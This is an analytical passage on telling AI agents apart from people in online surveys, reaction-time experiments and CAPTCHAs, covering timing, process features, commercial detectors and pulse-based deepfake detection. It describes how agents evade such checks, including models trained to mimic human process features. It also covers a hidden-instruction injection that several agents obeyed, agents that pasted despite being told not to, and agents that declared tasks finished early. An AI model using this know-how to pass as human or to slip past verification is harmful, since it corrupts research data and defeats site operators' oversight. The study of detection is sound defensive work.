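Very slow answers suggest that a model is at work, and very fast ones suggest a program. An attacker can avoid answering too fast more easily than answering too slowly, because a machine can always add a delay.

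The attention test described above discards any response within 100 milliseconds of a stimulus, on the assumption that the person pressed the key in anticipation. A program could avoid this rule by pausing briefly. In Rilla and colleagues' survey, respondents typed words they associated with AI into five boxes. The agent Manus filled four of the five in a median of a tenth of a second or less, and another agent, Browser Use, took about half a second or less on four of them. The other seven agents usually spent three seconds or more on each box. No person types a word in a tenth of a second, so a minimum time would have caught Manus. But it would have added little, because Google's reCAPTCHA v3 had already flagged Manus and Browser Use in every run.

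Slowness is harder for an agent to hide than speed, because waiting does not help, but it becomes weaker evidence of an agent as models get faster. It was never strong evidence about any individual, because people also stop to answer the phone or leave a survey open over lunch.

Rilla and colleagues paid each of their 3,242 human participants £0.75, at a rate of £9 an hour, so they expected the survey to take about five minutes. Some of the nine agents had median times shorter than that, and others had longer ones. Response times distinguished agents from people much less well than the content of written answers did. The agents with response times closest to those of humans were three small, freely downloadable models running on a single home graphics card, rather than the large commercial ones.

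Agents are now faster than people at some tasks, so a short deadline keeps people out while agents get through. Xu and colleagues designed aCAPTCHA, published in March 2026, for websites that want to admit only AI agents. The visitor reads a dense technical report, averaging 682 tokens (about 500 words), and has 15 seconds to answer a question about it. Two more rounds follow, and their texts refer to earlier rounds without repeating the answers, so the visitor has to remember those answers.

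Xu and colleagues tested the design on Claude Code, a commercial agent, in 20 sessions. Its median time was 7.1 seconds per round, and in 18 sessions it stayed within the limit in every round it played. These figures measure only speed. Wrong answers ended some sessions early, and the 20 sessions produced 47 of a possible 60 rounds. Since a session that stops early loses at most two rounds, at least seven sessions must have failed before the third round.

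The team calculated a minimum time for people from published measurements of human performance. Reading 682 tokens at 5 tokens per second takes about 136 seconds, choosing a response takes 0.35 seconds, and typing a ten-token answer takes about 11 seconds, for a total of 148 seconds. In a simulation that also varied text length and reading speed, the median was about 250 seconds. The team concluded that any limit between 16 and 89 seconds would admit at least 95% of agent sessions, judged by speed alone, and at most 5% of people.

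No human has taken the test, and people could finish in less than the estimated 148 seconds, which assumes that they read every word. Someone in a hurry would read the question first and then scan for the relevant passage, though this might not save much time because the texts are written to make simple searching difficult. A person would still have to be about ten times faster than the estimate to meet a 15-second limit.

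Xu and colleagues expect the gap to grow, because models will get faster while human reading speed stays the same. If a website verifies visitors with a task that is mostly reading, a deadline short enough to stop an agent would already be too short for people.

### The dispute over reaction times

Psychologists had more reason than survey researchers to think that their data were safe from AI agents. Many online psychology experiments measure reaction times, where effects of a few tens of milliseconds matter, and a program that only chose plausible answers would not reproduce those effects.

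In February 2026, Van der Stigchel, Strauch and colleagues reported in *Will online behavioral research follow the fate of online survey research?* signs that bots might already be taking part in online behavioral experiments. They ran a Posner cueing task with 39 participants from Prolific. In this task, a cue suggests where on the screen a target will appear, and people usually respond faster when the cue is right.

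The team looked for three features of human reaction times. They are skewed, with a long tail of slow responses, they vary more in conditions where the person is slower on average, and they are autocorrelated, meaning that slow responses tend to follow slow ones. The team also simulated a bot that drew each reaction time independently from a normal distribution with the same average and spread as the real data. Several participants resembled the simulation on one or more features. The researchers called for routine screening of all online reaction-time data, including published data.

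The evidence was thin. The simulated bot was based on an assumption about how bots behave, and the team had no real bot to compare it with. The correlation between average and spread was calculated from six conditions per person, and with six points a correlation must exceed about 0.81 to differ reliably from zero. If one person in 20 looked bot-like on each feature by chance, and the features were independent, about 14% of people, or five or six of the 39, would look bot-like on at least one. Different participants showed different signs, which Van der Stigchel and colleagues took as a hint that bots vary in sophistication, but chance would produce the same pattern.

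In *Online behavioral studies are safe for now*, Chetverikov (2026) reanalyzed the data and compared them with data from a similar offline task, where bots are not a plausible explanation. He concluded that unusual response times do not imply bots. He worried that reviewers would cite the letter to demand that researchers prove their participants were human. He also argued that building a bot for one particular experiment would cost more than it could earn.

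In *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI* (2026), the original team of Özüdoğru, Van der Stigchel and colleagues agreed that Chetverikov had "convincingly demonstrated" that the three features could not establish that bots were present. They then published videos of bots, created only by prompting an AI, that completed three standard tasks. Link, Özüdoğru and colleagues, in *Of Bots and Men*, identify these as the Posner task, the Stroop task (naming the ink color of a word that spells a different color) and a copying task.

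The two sides were partly answering different questions. Chetverikov's reanalysis undermined the claim that bots had entered this dataset, and the videos do not change that. They do weaken his economic argument, because prompting an AI is much cheaper than writing a bot by hand. But a video of a bot finishing a task does not show that its data would look human, and a researcher who analyzed the data might still detect the bot.

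### How closely agents can imitate human timing

In *An AI agent can complete the Attention Network Test*, Huskey, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested an AI agent on a task in which people press a key to report which way an arrow points. Sometimes a cue warns them that the arrow is coming or shows where it will appear, and neighboring arrows may point the same way or the opposite way. Differences in reaction time between these conditions give separate scores for alerting, orienting and executive control.

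The researchers ran their agent on a live online version of the test and compared it with 796 people who had taken the same version at three universities. The agent answered 95.8% of trials correctly. Its three scores were 65.1, 52.1 and 72.6 milliseconds, all within the human range, and its reaction times were about as skewed as people's. A model that needed several seconds to process each picture could hardly have produced differences this small, so the timing presumably came from the agent's code.

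The agent's reaction times still differed from people's in two ways. They clustered around two separate values, because the agent sometimes failed to detect a stimulus, and they were more strongly autocorrelated. Van der Stigchel and colleagues had expected bots to show an autocorrelation near zero, so their screening rule would have treated this agent's autocorrelation as a sign that it was human.

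This result supports both sides of the dispute. Millisecond-level imitation is possible, but it took the researchers seven revisions of the code, a close study of this experiment, and repeated access to the agent's own results. An ordinary participant normally takes an online study once and does not see the data analysis. Huskey and colleagues consider widespread use unlikely in the near term for complex tasks, although they expect the effort to fall as tools improve. A researcher can make practice harder by changing details of the experiment and not publishing the working version before data collection ends.

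Link and colleagues tested an agent on the maze task, where timing depends on meaning. People read a sentence one word at a time, choosing at each point which of two words continues it. The agent received a link to the experiment and a request to behave like a human, and it could write its own program. Its average accuracy and response times were very close to people's, but its times varied differently with the sentence. It exaggerated the slowdown people show at the end of a sentence. It also failed to slow down at one point in complex sentences where people do, as a theory of human reading predicts.

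An agent can easily match an average response time because it needs only a single number, but to match how times vary with the material, it needs something like a working model of human reading. Consistent with this, Fernandez and colleagues' agents reproduced the expected relations between response time and task conditions in only 30 of 217 cases, although the researchers had switched off the deadlines in those experiments. These relations are also less sensitive to equipment than raw speed is. In *An Online Cross-Sectional Research Domain Criteria (RDoC) Positive Valence Assessment Study*, responses on a reward task were about 20 milliseconds slower online than in the laboratory, but the gap between reward and neutral trials did not detectably differ between the two settings.

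Link and colleagues built classifiers that combined response times, accuracy and the effects of the material. They trained the first only on human data. It caught every agent, but only 35% of the participants it flagged were agents. When they added a second classifier trained on both human and agent data, the combination made no errors. When they told the agent to imitate people on every measure the classifiers used, the classifier still caught 90% of the agent data and flagged no people.

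That is a good result against an agent that was trying to adapt, but it depends on training with examples of the agent's behavior. Researchers screening an ordinary online study usually have only human data, so they are left with something closer to the first classifier and its many false alarms.

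## How a task is carried out

A visitor to a page leaves process evidence, which includes response times, the order of clicks, the path of the pointer, mistakes and corrections, and whether text was typed or pasted. Checks that use this evidence assume that an agent can give the same answers as people without reaching them in the same way.

People who repeat a list of digits tend to remember the first and last ones best, and they often swap two digits in the middle. A program that repeats as many lists correctly may make quite different mistakes in the others. If so, a website could tell them apart by their mistakes instead of their scores, and would not have to make the task harder each time models improved.

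### Thirty short tasks

*Process Matters more than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines* tests this claim on CogCAPTCHA30, a set of 30 tasks. One is an ordinary picture CAPTCHA, and nearly all the others are classic cognitive psychology tasks, shortened to at most ten trials and less than a minute each. The team kept data from 97 Prolific workers and ran GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 through the whole set 50 times each. For every task they recorded one performance score and several process features, most of which psychologists already used to study that task.

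People and agents did equally well on the picture CAPTCHA, but they differed in the order they clicked the squares, how often they changed direction across the grid, and how many extra squares they selected.

The agents' scores were statistically indistinguishable from people's on 13 of the 30 tasks. The team trained a classifier for each task and measured the probability that it rates a random agent as more agent-like than a random person, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On those 13 tasks, the classifiers averaged 0.55 using only the scores and 0.88 using the process features.

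The 0.55 was close to guaranteed, because the team had selected tasks on which the scores did not differ. Across all 30 tasks, a fairer comparison, scores alone gave 0.77 and process features about 0.87. The more informative finding is that process features worked equally well whether or not the agents matched people's scores. Roundtable's *CAPTCHAs can still detect AI agents*, an overview by three of the four researchers, describes similarity in output and similarity in process as "uncorrelated" across the tasks.

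A value of 0.88 is still too low for a website to rely on a single task. Suppose the classifier's ratings follow bell curves of equal width for people and for agents. The centers of the two curves then lie about 1.66 standard deviations apart. If a website sets its cut-off so that 2% of people fail, the share of agents it catches after *n* independent tasks is

Φ(1.66√*n* − 2.05),

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. One task catches about 35% of agents, two catch 62%, and four catch 90%. Features from different tasks correlated only weakly in this study, so treating the tasks as independent is reasonable. But four tasks could take a visitor up to four minutes, which is tolerable at the start of a paid experiment and far too long for a sign-up page.

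These figures probably overstate how well the method works. The classifiers were trained and tested on different runs of the same three agents. Fifty runs of one model are likely to resemble each other, so a classifier can learn patterns specific to that model, which a fourth model may not share. The classifiers also learned human behavior only from the 97 people, who all came from a single panel.

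Differences in the instructions may also explain some of the gap. In one task, people turned over tiles with hidden numbers to decide which of two rows had the higher values, and they were told that each tile would lose them points. The agents' prompt, as printed in the paper, does not mention a penalty, so an agent that turned over more tiles than people did may have had no reason to stop sooner.

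The researchers also have a commercial interest in the result, since three of the four work for Roundtable, which sells Proof of Human, a detector built on the same idea.

### Which human habits agents already have

Fernandez and colleagues tested AI agents for 39 effects that earlier studies had established in people. Their CogArena consists of ten psychology experiments in an ordinary browser. Four inexpensive models each went through every experiment ten times, for 400 sessions in all.

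Agents reproduced some effects almost every time the data allowed a test. They always preferred to save more lives in moral dilemmas, and they always cooperated in a repeated game after the other player had cooperated. In 90% of sessions they distinguished phishing emails from genuine ones better than chance. They never recognized pictures they had seen earlier better than chance (0 of 25 sessions), and in a foraging game they never stayed longer at a patch when traveling to the next one was costly (0 of 32). They also never responded faster when moving dots were easier to read (0 of 21), but the software is the likely cause, since a single screenshot shows no motion.

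The team sorted the effects into capacities and biases. A capacity is a pattern that anyone doing the task well would show, such as staying longer in a foraging patch when reaching the next one takes more time or effort. A bias is a departure from the best strategy, or a preference that no strategy requires, such as sparing the young in a moral dilemma. Agents reproduced capacities in 31% of testable cases and biases in 66%.

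In these experiments, agents reproduced human quirks more easily than they did the task well, the opposite of what the argument from human memory would lead one to expect. Screening out respondents who lack the usual moral preferences will therefore remove few agents. The remaining gaps are largely in ability, so a check that uses them is likely to become less effective as models improve, just as a puzzle does. A stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, already came closer to the human pattern, scoring 0.66 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.49 for the four cheaper models. It ran only once per task, so the size of its lead is uncertain.

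CogArena cannot yet serve as a human check, because no people have taken its versions of the experiments. It counted an effect as reproduced only if the effect was statistically significant within one session. Psychologists usually find such effects by averaging over many people, so some real people would miss several of them. Agents showed only 40% of the testable effects even in sessions that passed every completion test, but without a human figure for comparison, a score like that is not evidence that a participant is an agent. Agents were also inconsistent, with 60 of 139 combinations of model and effect succeeding in some sessions and failing in others.

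In 191 of the 400 sessions, the agent was easier to detect because it declared the task finished and stopped before the experiment had ended. A researcher can easily discard unfinished sessions, but agents that finish remain in the data, and even a script that pressed random valid keys finished every time.

### Valid answers and valid movements

Fernandez and colleagues looked at patterns across many trials. A website that uses a single puzzle has less data, but it can still examine the movements that produced the answer. Song, Su and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on ten types of CAPTCHA in *HLL* ("Humanity's Last Line of Verification"). For eight of the types, they also ran a version that required both the right answer and a valid record of how the agent reached it.

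Pass rates fell from 88.0% to 23.8% for Claude Opus 4.6, from 65.8% to 26.3% for GPT-5.4, and from 71.3% to 45.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The team also made harder versions of five of the eight types, which allows a comparison of the two ways to strengthen a CAPTCHA. The table gives average pass rates over those five types.

| Model | Ordinary puzzles | Harder puzzles | Ordinary puzzles, valid record required |
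|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98% | 62% | 20% |
| GPT-5.4 | 79% | 37% | 28% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74% | 24% | 40% |

The record requirement hurt Opus and GPT-5.4 more than the harder puzzles did, while the harder puzzles hurt Gemini more. Harder puzzles also burden people. Checking the record adds no work for someone who drags a slider with a mouse, which is the main attraction of process evidence for a website.

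The rules for a valid record depend on the puzzle. When the visitor has to drag something, the record must show the drag starting, covering enough distance and ending, without jumps. When the visitor has to restore a scrambled picture, no swap may change more tiles than a single swap can. Other rules reject a visitor who keeps making the same wrong selection. In the two puzzle types where the visitor clicks targets in order, the clicks must not land at suspiciously similar distances from the center of each target.

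Only the last of these rules is clearly about how people behave, since a person's clicks scatter and a program's may not. The others mostly test whether the agent's controls work. Any mouse produces a continuous drag, and so would any well-made software that moves a pointer. The results for individual puzzles also suggest this. Opus restored 96.5% of the scrambled pictures when only the answer counted, and none when the record also had to be valid. On a board puzzle with similar rules, its pass rate fell only from 63% to 60%. The drop on the picture puzzle looks like one consistent fault in how the model and its software carried out the swaps, and a developer who found the fault could fix it without making the model any more human.

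The figures for individual types are also noisy. GPT-5.4 restored 36.5% of the pictures under the ordinary rules and 50.3% under the stricter ones. Adding a condition cannot raise the success rate of the same attempts, so the increase came from either chance or some difference between the two versions.

Song and colleagues report no results for people. Someone who moves a slider with the keyboard or a switch device produces no drag, so a rule that requires one would always reject them.

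A gap between how well people and agents use a task's controls is useful to an operator while it lasts, whatever it measures. Tasks that rely on it take honest visitors little effort and stop many off-the-shelf agents. But the gap depends on the current generation of agent software, and there is no psychological reason to expect it to persist.

### Process evidence in surveys

Survey researchers cannot choose which AI agents their respondents use, so the variety of agents matters more to them than any one agent's weakness. Rilla and colleagues gave nine agents a survey with 16 pass-or-fail checks. Every agent failed at least one check, but no single check reliably caught all nine.

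The pattern of failures closely matched the software the agents ran on. Five of the agents ran on Nanobrowser, a free browser extension that gave the model the page's text and structure but no picture. The other four were commercial products that also used screenshots. The table shows the share of runs in which each check caught an agent.

| Check | Five agents on Nanobrowser | Browser Use and Manus | Perplexity Comet and GPT Agent |
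|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction hidden in the feedback page | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| reCAPTCHA v3 score | 0% to 30% | 100% | 0% and 60% |
| Attempt to paste text | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Invisible checkbox | 50% to 95% | 100% and 58% | 15% and 3% |

The first three checks together would have caught all 360 runs. That is a strong argument for combining checks, but which three to combine is clear only in hindsight. Each check detected a trait of particular software, and a tenth agent might have none of those traits. The hidden instruction, which told the respondent to name mango as a favorite ice cream flavor, worked on exactly the agents that read the page as text. An update that gave those agents a picture of the page might stop it from working.

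The prompt told every agent to type its answers, never paste them, and ignore embedded commands, but Comet and GPT Agent pasted in every run, and all five Nanobrowser agents followed the hidden instruction. The team did not train or otherwise adapt the agents to pass its checks, so the results don't show how well the checks would work against an attacker who did.

Hidden text rarely causes real people to be rejected, because they cannot respond to what they cannot see. Blind respondents are the likely exceptions, since their screen readers may read the text aloud. Paste logging is more likely to cause false rejections, because people sometimes paste their own words.

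Rilla and colleagues concluded that free text separated agents from people better than timing, clicks or self-ratings. They converted each written answer into a list of 1,024 numbers, which are similar for texts of similar meaning, and measured the distance between the average human answer and the average agent answer as

*D* = √ Σⱼ ((μ*ʜ*ⱼ − μ*ₛ*ⱼ) / σⱼ)²,

where μ*ʜ*ⱼ and μ*ₛ*ⱼ are the human and agent averages of the *j*th number and σⱼ is its spread. The median distance for text was 21.1 for the three fully open agents and 16.0 for the four commercial ones, far above the distances for the other measures.

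But the formula favors text because it adds up differences over all 1,024 numbers, while a response time is a single number. If agents differed from people by half a standard deviation on everything, the distance would be 0.5 for response time and 16 for text. The distances therefore don't show that text is the better signal. They also compare groups, while a researcher has to judge individuals. Many small differences can add up to a reliable test, so free text may well be the best signal available, but the study does not measure how many agents a text-based test would catch or how many people it would wrongly flag.

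Free text is also output, and the 30-task study found output to be the weaker evidence. The two results are compatible because that study reduced output to one accuracy score per task, which holds far less information than a paragraph. The amount of information in a response probably matters more than whether it counts as process or output.

In surveys, process records can also show that a real person had help writing an answer. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, logged keystrokes, pasting and switches between browser tabs while 250 people answered questions about drones and privacy in the summer of 2025. Suspected use of AI ranged from under 10% on Prolific to over 80% on Mechanical Turk. Those who used AI had a chatbot open in another tab rather than a browser agent, so a CAPTCHA at the start of the survey would have correctly passed all the participants.

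These records tie the check to the work much better than a test before the task does, because they cover the same minutes in which the person produces the answers. They are not proof, since Xu and Malkin could not confirm which answers came from a model and built their criteria by inspecting the same data. Blocking the clipboard did not solve the problem either, and on Mechanical Turk it lowered the quality of the data. A paste log that exposes a person using a chatbot would miss most agents, since seven of the nine in the other study never tried to paste. A hired person who does the whole task by hand also leaves an entirely human record.

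### Commercial detectors

Most websites buy such checks as a service that watches visitors in the background and returns a verdict. Roundtable's *Benchmarking Bot Detection Systems Against Modern AI Agents* compares five of these services: Google's reCAPTCHA v3, hCaptcha, FingerprintJS Pro, Cloudflare Turnstile and Roundtable's own Proof of Human. The company sent simple scripts, browser automation tools and AI agents through five web tasks, such as a sign-up form and a product review, with ten trials for each combination, or 150 sessions per service. Detection rates ranged from 33% to 87%, and Proof of Human scored highest.

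The two services that rely mainly on the visitor's device and network came last, and the three that also use behavior did better. This is plausible, because an agent using a real browser on an ordinary computer has a device that looks normal. But the benchmark is better evidence for the general point about behavior than for the ranking, because the vendor chose the tasks, the bots and the criteria for counting a detection. It also counted hCaptcha as successful whenever a puzzle appeared and the agent did not solve it, although many agents declined to try. Roundtable notes that most agents could easily solve the puzzles when they tried, so hCaptcha's result is an upper limit.

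The benchmark included no human visitors, so a service that flagged everyone would have scored 100%. A high score therefore means little without a measure of false rejections. Roundtable acknowledges this, and also that it did not test attackers who adapt and that other researchers cannot reproduce the data.

The overall rate also mixes easy targets with difficult ones. Only 50 of the 150 sessions were AI agents, so a service that caught every script and automation tool could reach 87% while catching just 30 of the agents. Results for the same product also differ between studies. Roundtable shows an example of ChatGPT's agent getting past reCAPTCHA v3, but in the survey by Rilla and colleagues, reCAPTCHA v3 flagged what appears to be the same agent in 60% of its runs and caught 34% of all 360 runs. The reCAPTCHA v3 score also reflects the visitor's history on other sites, so two testers with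 different histories can get different verdicts on the same agent.

### When the attacker knows the features

Nearly all these results are for agents not adapted to the check. CogCAPTCHA30 also tried to train models to pass its own test, using three tasks that work as plain text: the tile task, a card-sorting task whose rule changes without warning, and a gambling task in which the player picks repeatedly from four decks with different risks.

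In the first method, a model learned to predict each choice that people made. The second method added a penalty for behaving unlike people over the whole run. The training minimized

*L* = *L*ᶜʰᵒⁱᶜᵉ + λ Σₖ *w*ₖ ((*f*ₖ − μₖ) / σₖ)²,

where *L*ᶜʰᵒⁱᶜᵉ measures errors in predicting single choices, *f*ₖ is the model's value on process feature *k*, and μₖ and σₖ are the human average and spread. The weights *w*ₖ and λ set how much each part counts. One feature of the gambling task, for example, is "stickiness", the tendency to stay with the same deck. If the model has just picked deck C and gives it a probability of 0.30 for the next pick, its stickiness on that trial is 0.30. The training averages this over the run and pushes the model toward the human average.

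The team applied both methods to five open models with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. It then measured how often a classifier that had learned from people and from untrained models judged a run to be human. For comparison, it used Centaur, a model that other researchers had trained on more than ten million human choices from over 160 experiments.

| Model | Same task, target features | Same task, withheld features | Different task |
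|---|---|---|---|
| Five models that learned single choices | 42% | 34% | 17% |
| Five models that also learned process features | 66% | 39% | 20% |
| Centaur | 44% | 43% | not tested |

Without this training, GPT-5 passed as human in 7.6% of runs, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did, and the five open models averaged 11%. Training on the process features therefore closed much of the gap. Withholding some of the features from training removed about half of that gain, and switching to a different task removed most of it.

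Roundtable says the gap disappears when the model has full information. That is nearly true for the largest model, which passed in 90.5% of runs, but two of the others passed in only about half. Oddly, the largest model's features were further from the human averages than those of the smaller models. It seems to have avoided looking like the untrained models without looking especially like people. A classifier that had also learned from some trained models might have caught it, as happened when Link and colleagues added agent data to theirs.

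This experiment supports a common objection to process evidence, that it works only while the features stay secret. Roundtable concedes that the test is robust if "the model does not know how it will be evaluated". In Zhang and colleagues' contest for survey checks, the agent whose builder knew the tests was never caught. Such secrets are hard to keep. The list of tasks and features in CogCAPTCHA30 is public, a company's former employees know what its product measures, and an attacker who can try many times learns something from every rejection. Such a check also would not meet the 2003 definition of a CAPTCHA, which does not let a test rely on secrecy.

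The researchers reply that a website could generate new tasks automatically and keep changing which features it measures, so an attacker who has learned last month's features would gain little. This resembles encryption, where the method can be public because the key is secret and easy to replace. Whether this works depends on how many useful features there are and how much learning one set helps an attacker learn the next.

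Changing the features within one task is weak protection, because the largest model still passed in 59% of runs on features it had not trained on. Changing the task is much stronger protection, with a pass rate of 20%. But each model was trained on one task and tested on another, while a determined attacker could train on all 30 tasks and on any other published experiment with human data. Centaur is the closest test of that strategy. It had not been trained on the features in the classifier, and it passed about 44% of the time on one set of features and 43% on the other. It imitates human choices in general, and changing the features does not remove that ability.

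Centaur works only with text, so it could not attempt most of the 30 tasks, and no one has yet combined such a model with good control of a browser. The defense is also untested, because the automatic supply of new tasks is so far only a proposal. Each new task would need data from people, including older people and those who use assistive devices, to establish what normal behavior looks like. It would also need a trial against current agents to confirm that they still behave differently. A company with many customers could gather the human data from its ordinary traffic if it could be sure which visitors were human.

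## Signals from the body

An AI agent can learn to move a pointer the way people do, but it has no heartbeat, eyes or vocal cords. Some human verification checks therefore measure the body of whoever is at the device. An agent is more likely to pass these checks if it can generate more realistic faces and voices, or if a person completes them on its behalf, but better reasoning does not help.

A bodily signal shows that a person did the task only if three statements are true:

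1. The signal comes from a living person, not from generated video, a recording or a robot.
2. The signal comes from the sensor that the operator believes is sending it.
3. The person at the sensor did the task.

Research on face and pulse detection mostly concerns whether the signal comes from a living person. A more accurate detector gives an operator stronger evidence for that statement, but not for the other two.

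### What sensors can pick up

Software can use an ordinary webcam to estimate where a person is looking, how their head is turned and which facial muscles are moving, and to recover their pulse from changes in skin color. Measuring pupil size and iris patterns usually requires a closer or infrared camera. Microphones pick up the voice, and a phone's motion sensors detect the jolt of a finger on the screen and the slight tremor of the hand. *A-Live* (2026) proposes using such involuntary movements for a liveness check, which tests whether a sensor is facing a living person.

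Recognizing a face is a different task from checking that it belongs to a live person. Uzun, Chung and colleagues (2018), in *rtCaptcha*, enrolled ten people with four commercial face-recognition services and submitted cartoon versions of their pictures. The services accepted 36 of the 40 cartoons.

### How a camera reads a pulse

Each heartbeat pushes blood into the small vessels of the face. Blood absorbs more light than the tissue around it, so the skin darkens with every beat, too little for the eye to notice but enough for a camera to detect. Measuring the pulse this way is called remote photoplethysmography, or rPPG.

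The software finds the face and averages the red, green and blue values over the skin in every frame, because the noise in a single pixel would drown out the pulse. Ten seconds of video at 30 frames per second gives 300 values for each color. It then divides each color by its own average over time, which gives three series, *R*, *G* and *B*. A widely used method called CHROM, as Harraq (2026), in *Pulse or Provenance?*, sets it out, combines them into one signal *S*:

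*X* = 3*R* − 2*G*

*Y* = 1.5*R* + *G* − 1.5*B*

*S* = *X* − α*Y*

Here α is the spread of *X* divided by the spread of *Y*. If the light in the room dims, all three colors fall by the same proportion, as do *X* and *Y*, so the subtraction removes most of the change. A heartbeat mostly affects green, which pushes *X* and *Y* in opposite directions, so the subtraction strengthens the pulse signal.

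Finally, the software discards everything outside the range of human heart rates, roughly 0.7 to 4 beats per second, and looks for the strongest remaining frequency. A peak at 1.2 beats per second means a pulse of 72 per minute. Without further processing, a recording of *T* seconds can only separate frequencies at least about 60/*T* beats per minute apart. That is 6 beats per minute for a ten-second video and 30 for a two-second selfie, so the visitor has to sit still for a while.

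The method works on genuine video. Yang, Ouzar and Boubchir (2026), in *Beyond Ambiguous Visual Cues*, compared it with contact sensors worn by the people on camera and found an average error of 3.13 beats per minute.

### Generated faces with a pulse

Researchers who built deepfake detectors on this method assumed that a generated face would have no pulse. In 2025 Clemens Seibold, Peter Eisert and colleagues showed that this was wrong for face swaps, a common kind of fake in which software replaces the face in a real video. They filmed twelve people, measured the heartbeat of some of them with contact sensors, and swapped other faces onto the recordings. The heart rate they read from the videos was off by an average of 1.8 beats per minute in the genuine recordings and 1.9 or 3.2 in the fakes, depending on the swapping program. According to Fraunhofer HHI (2025), the German institute where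 the team works, the fakes keep the pulse of the person in the original footage. A face swap follows the original frame by frame and copies its faint color changes along with the expressions. Eisert told BBC Science Focus that this was probably "the fate of all deepfake detectors", since the fakes keep improving.

A pulse that a deepfake inherits from its source video shows that a living person was in front of a camera at some point. It does not show whose face is on the screen or when the video was recorded.

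An AI agent working alone has no such person to film, so it would need a face animated from a still picture, known as a talking-face fake when speech drives it. *PulseGuard* (2026), an earlier paper by Harraq and Tamer Aldwairi, argued that pulse detection should work best on these fakes, because a still picture has no pulse to pass on. Yang and colleagues' measurements support this to some extent. The average heart-rate error was 5.70 beats per minute for face swaps and 12.51 for motion transfer, which animates one person's face with another's movements. But they needed contact-sensor readings of the true heart rate to calculate those errors. A website has no such readings for its visitors, so it can only check whether the signal looks like some pulse.

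Harraq's later paper, from November 2026, tested whether pulse-based detectors respond to a pulse at all. It used AUC, the same kind of score as the CogCAPTCHA30 study, on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A detector using the CHROM signal from the face scored 0.998 on talking-face fakes, but it also scored 0.998 on a patch of background with no skin. A program designed to extract the pulse scored lower, at 0.869. Most of the useful information was in color changes of 4 to 12 per second, or 240 to 720 per minute, which is faster than a human heart beats. When Harraq added an artificial pulse to the fakes, 2.5% of them passed as real, compared with 2.0% without it.

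The detectors were apparently picking up flicker. A generator that works from a still picture generates each frame separately, so the small color errors in one frame are unrelated to those in the next. To test this explanation, Harraq took 199 genuine videos and animated each one from its own first frame, using two generators. Detectors distinguished the copies from the originals with an AUC between 0.77 and 0.93. When one of the generators instead rebuilt each frame from that same frame, the AUC was only 0.58. Each comparison had 32 to 34 test clips per class, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the pattern fits the explanation.

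A detector that relies on flicker stops being useful once generators stop flickering, and a better video model could well remove the flicker without anyone trying to imitate a heartbeat. False rejection is a more immediate problem. The same detector labeled 99.1% of genuine videos from a different research collection as fake, but only 1% of genuine YouTube clips gathered in the same way as its training data, because it had largely learned where videos come from. Website visitors use thousands of different cameras and connections, so most of their videos would resemble the unfamiliar collection. DeepFakesON-Phys, an older published detector, also transferred badly. *PulseGuard* cites a score of 0.999 for it on face swaps, but Harraq measured 0.575 on talking faces.

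Yang and colleagues trained a detector on the pulse signal together with gaze, head position and facial muscle movements. It reached an AUC of 0.93 on face swaps and 0.97 on motion transfer. They tested it on people who were not in the training data, but the fakes came from the same generators as in training, so the scores don't measure how well it would detect fakes from a new generator.

### Blood flow across the face

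Blood reaches different parts of the face at different times and with different strength, so Fraunhofer HHI proposes looking at local patterns of blood flow instead of one heart rate for the whole face. In the team's first experiments, a detector that used these patterns scored about 0.87, which is promising but far too low for a website to rely on when rejecting people. The Netherlands Forensic Institute is working on a similar idea. Its lead investigator, Zeno Geradts, is quoted in The Irish Times's *Scientists develop new way to detect deepfake videos* (2025) as saying that blood flow around the eyes, forehead and jaw is "exactly what's missing in deepfakes". Forensic Magazine's *Scientist Develops Method to Use Heartbeat to Reveal Deepfakes* describes that work as a conference preview of an unpublished method. Geradts's claim need not conflict with the German finding, since a fake could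 have the right overall pulse but the wrong pattern of blood flow across the face.

Local patterns are harder to measure, however. *Influences on rPPG-Based Spatial Blood Perfusion Maps* (2024) identifies noise as the main obstacle to reliable local readings. If software divides a face into 25 patches, each patch has a twenty-fifth of the pixels, and the random noise in its average is about five times as large as in the average for the whole face. Compressed webcam video would make the noise worse.

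Designers can also give a generated face a chosen pulse that varies from place to place on the skin. Fan, Echevarria and colleagues (2026), in *Heartian*, did this with three-dimensional head avatars built from videos of real people. On one dataset, the best standard pulse reader recovered the heart rate to within 1 beat per minute. On the others, errors ran from about 1 to 17 beats per minute, depending on the reader. These results concern heart rate, so they do not show that the pattern across the face would pass for real blood flow. The method has benign aims, such as training medical software, and runs offline on one recording at a time.

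### Asking for something on the spot

A pulse detected in a video does not show when the video was recorded. An on-camera challenge guards against recordings by requiring an unpredictable action within a few seconds, such as turning the head, covering an eye or speaking a new phrase.

rtCaptcha was an early version. The visitor saw a CAPTCHA of words or digits and read the answer aloud to the phone's camera, so the software could check the answer, the face, the voice and the time together. Uzun and colleagues tried it on 31 volunteers, mostly university students. They began speaking after 0.93 seconds on average and got 89.2% of the challenges right. A paid service that sends CAPTCHAs to human workers solved 96.2% of them but took 19 seconds on average and never less than 10.75. The best programs of the time averaged 6 seconds and were right about a third of the time. A five-second deadline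 therefore shut out programs and distant workers while giving users plenty of room.

The margin over programs has since shrunk or vanished because general-purpose models can now read most distorted English words and write a short answer in about half a second. Better models do not affect the margin over distant paid workers.

Later tests relied on physical actions that are hard to fake. *DF-Captcha* (2022) proposed asking callers to do things that are easy for people but hard for live deepfake software, such as holding a hand in front of the face. *Deepfake CAPTCHA* (2023) reported that one live face generator broke down as soon as the caller did anything beyond talking and basic expressions. *GOTCHA* (Mittal, Hegde and Memon, 2022) tested eight such challenges. Human judges of the resulting videos reached an AUC of 0.886, while automatic scoring reached 0.801.

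Whether people or programs are better at telling real from fake seems to depend on the material. In *PITCH* (2024), a study of spoken challenges against cloned voices on phone calls, people were right 72.6% of the time and programs 87.7%. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026), 195 people judged videos without any such challenge. They were right about 76% of the videos overall and 72% of the deepfakes, and they were as confident about the deepfakes as about the real videos. An interviewer's feeling that the person on the call is genuine is therefore weak evidence.

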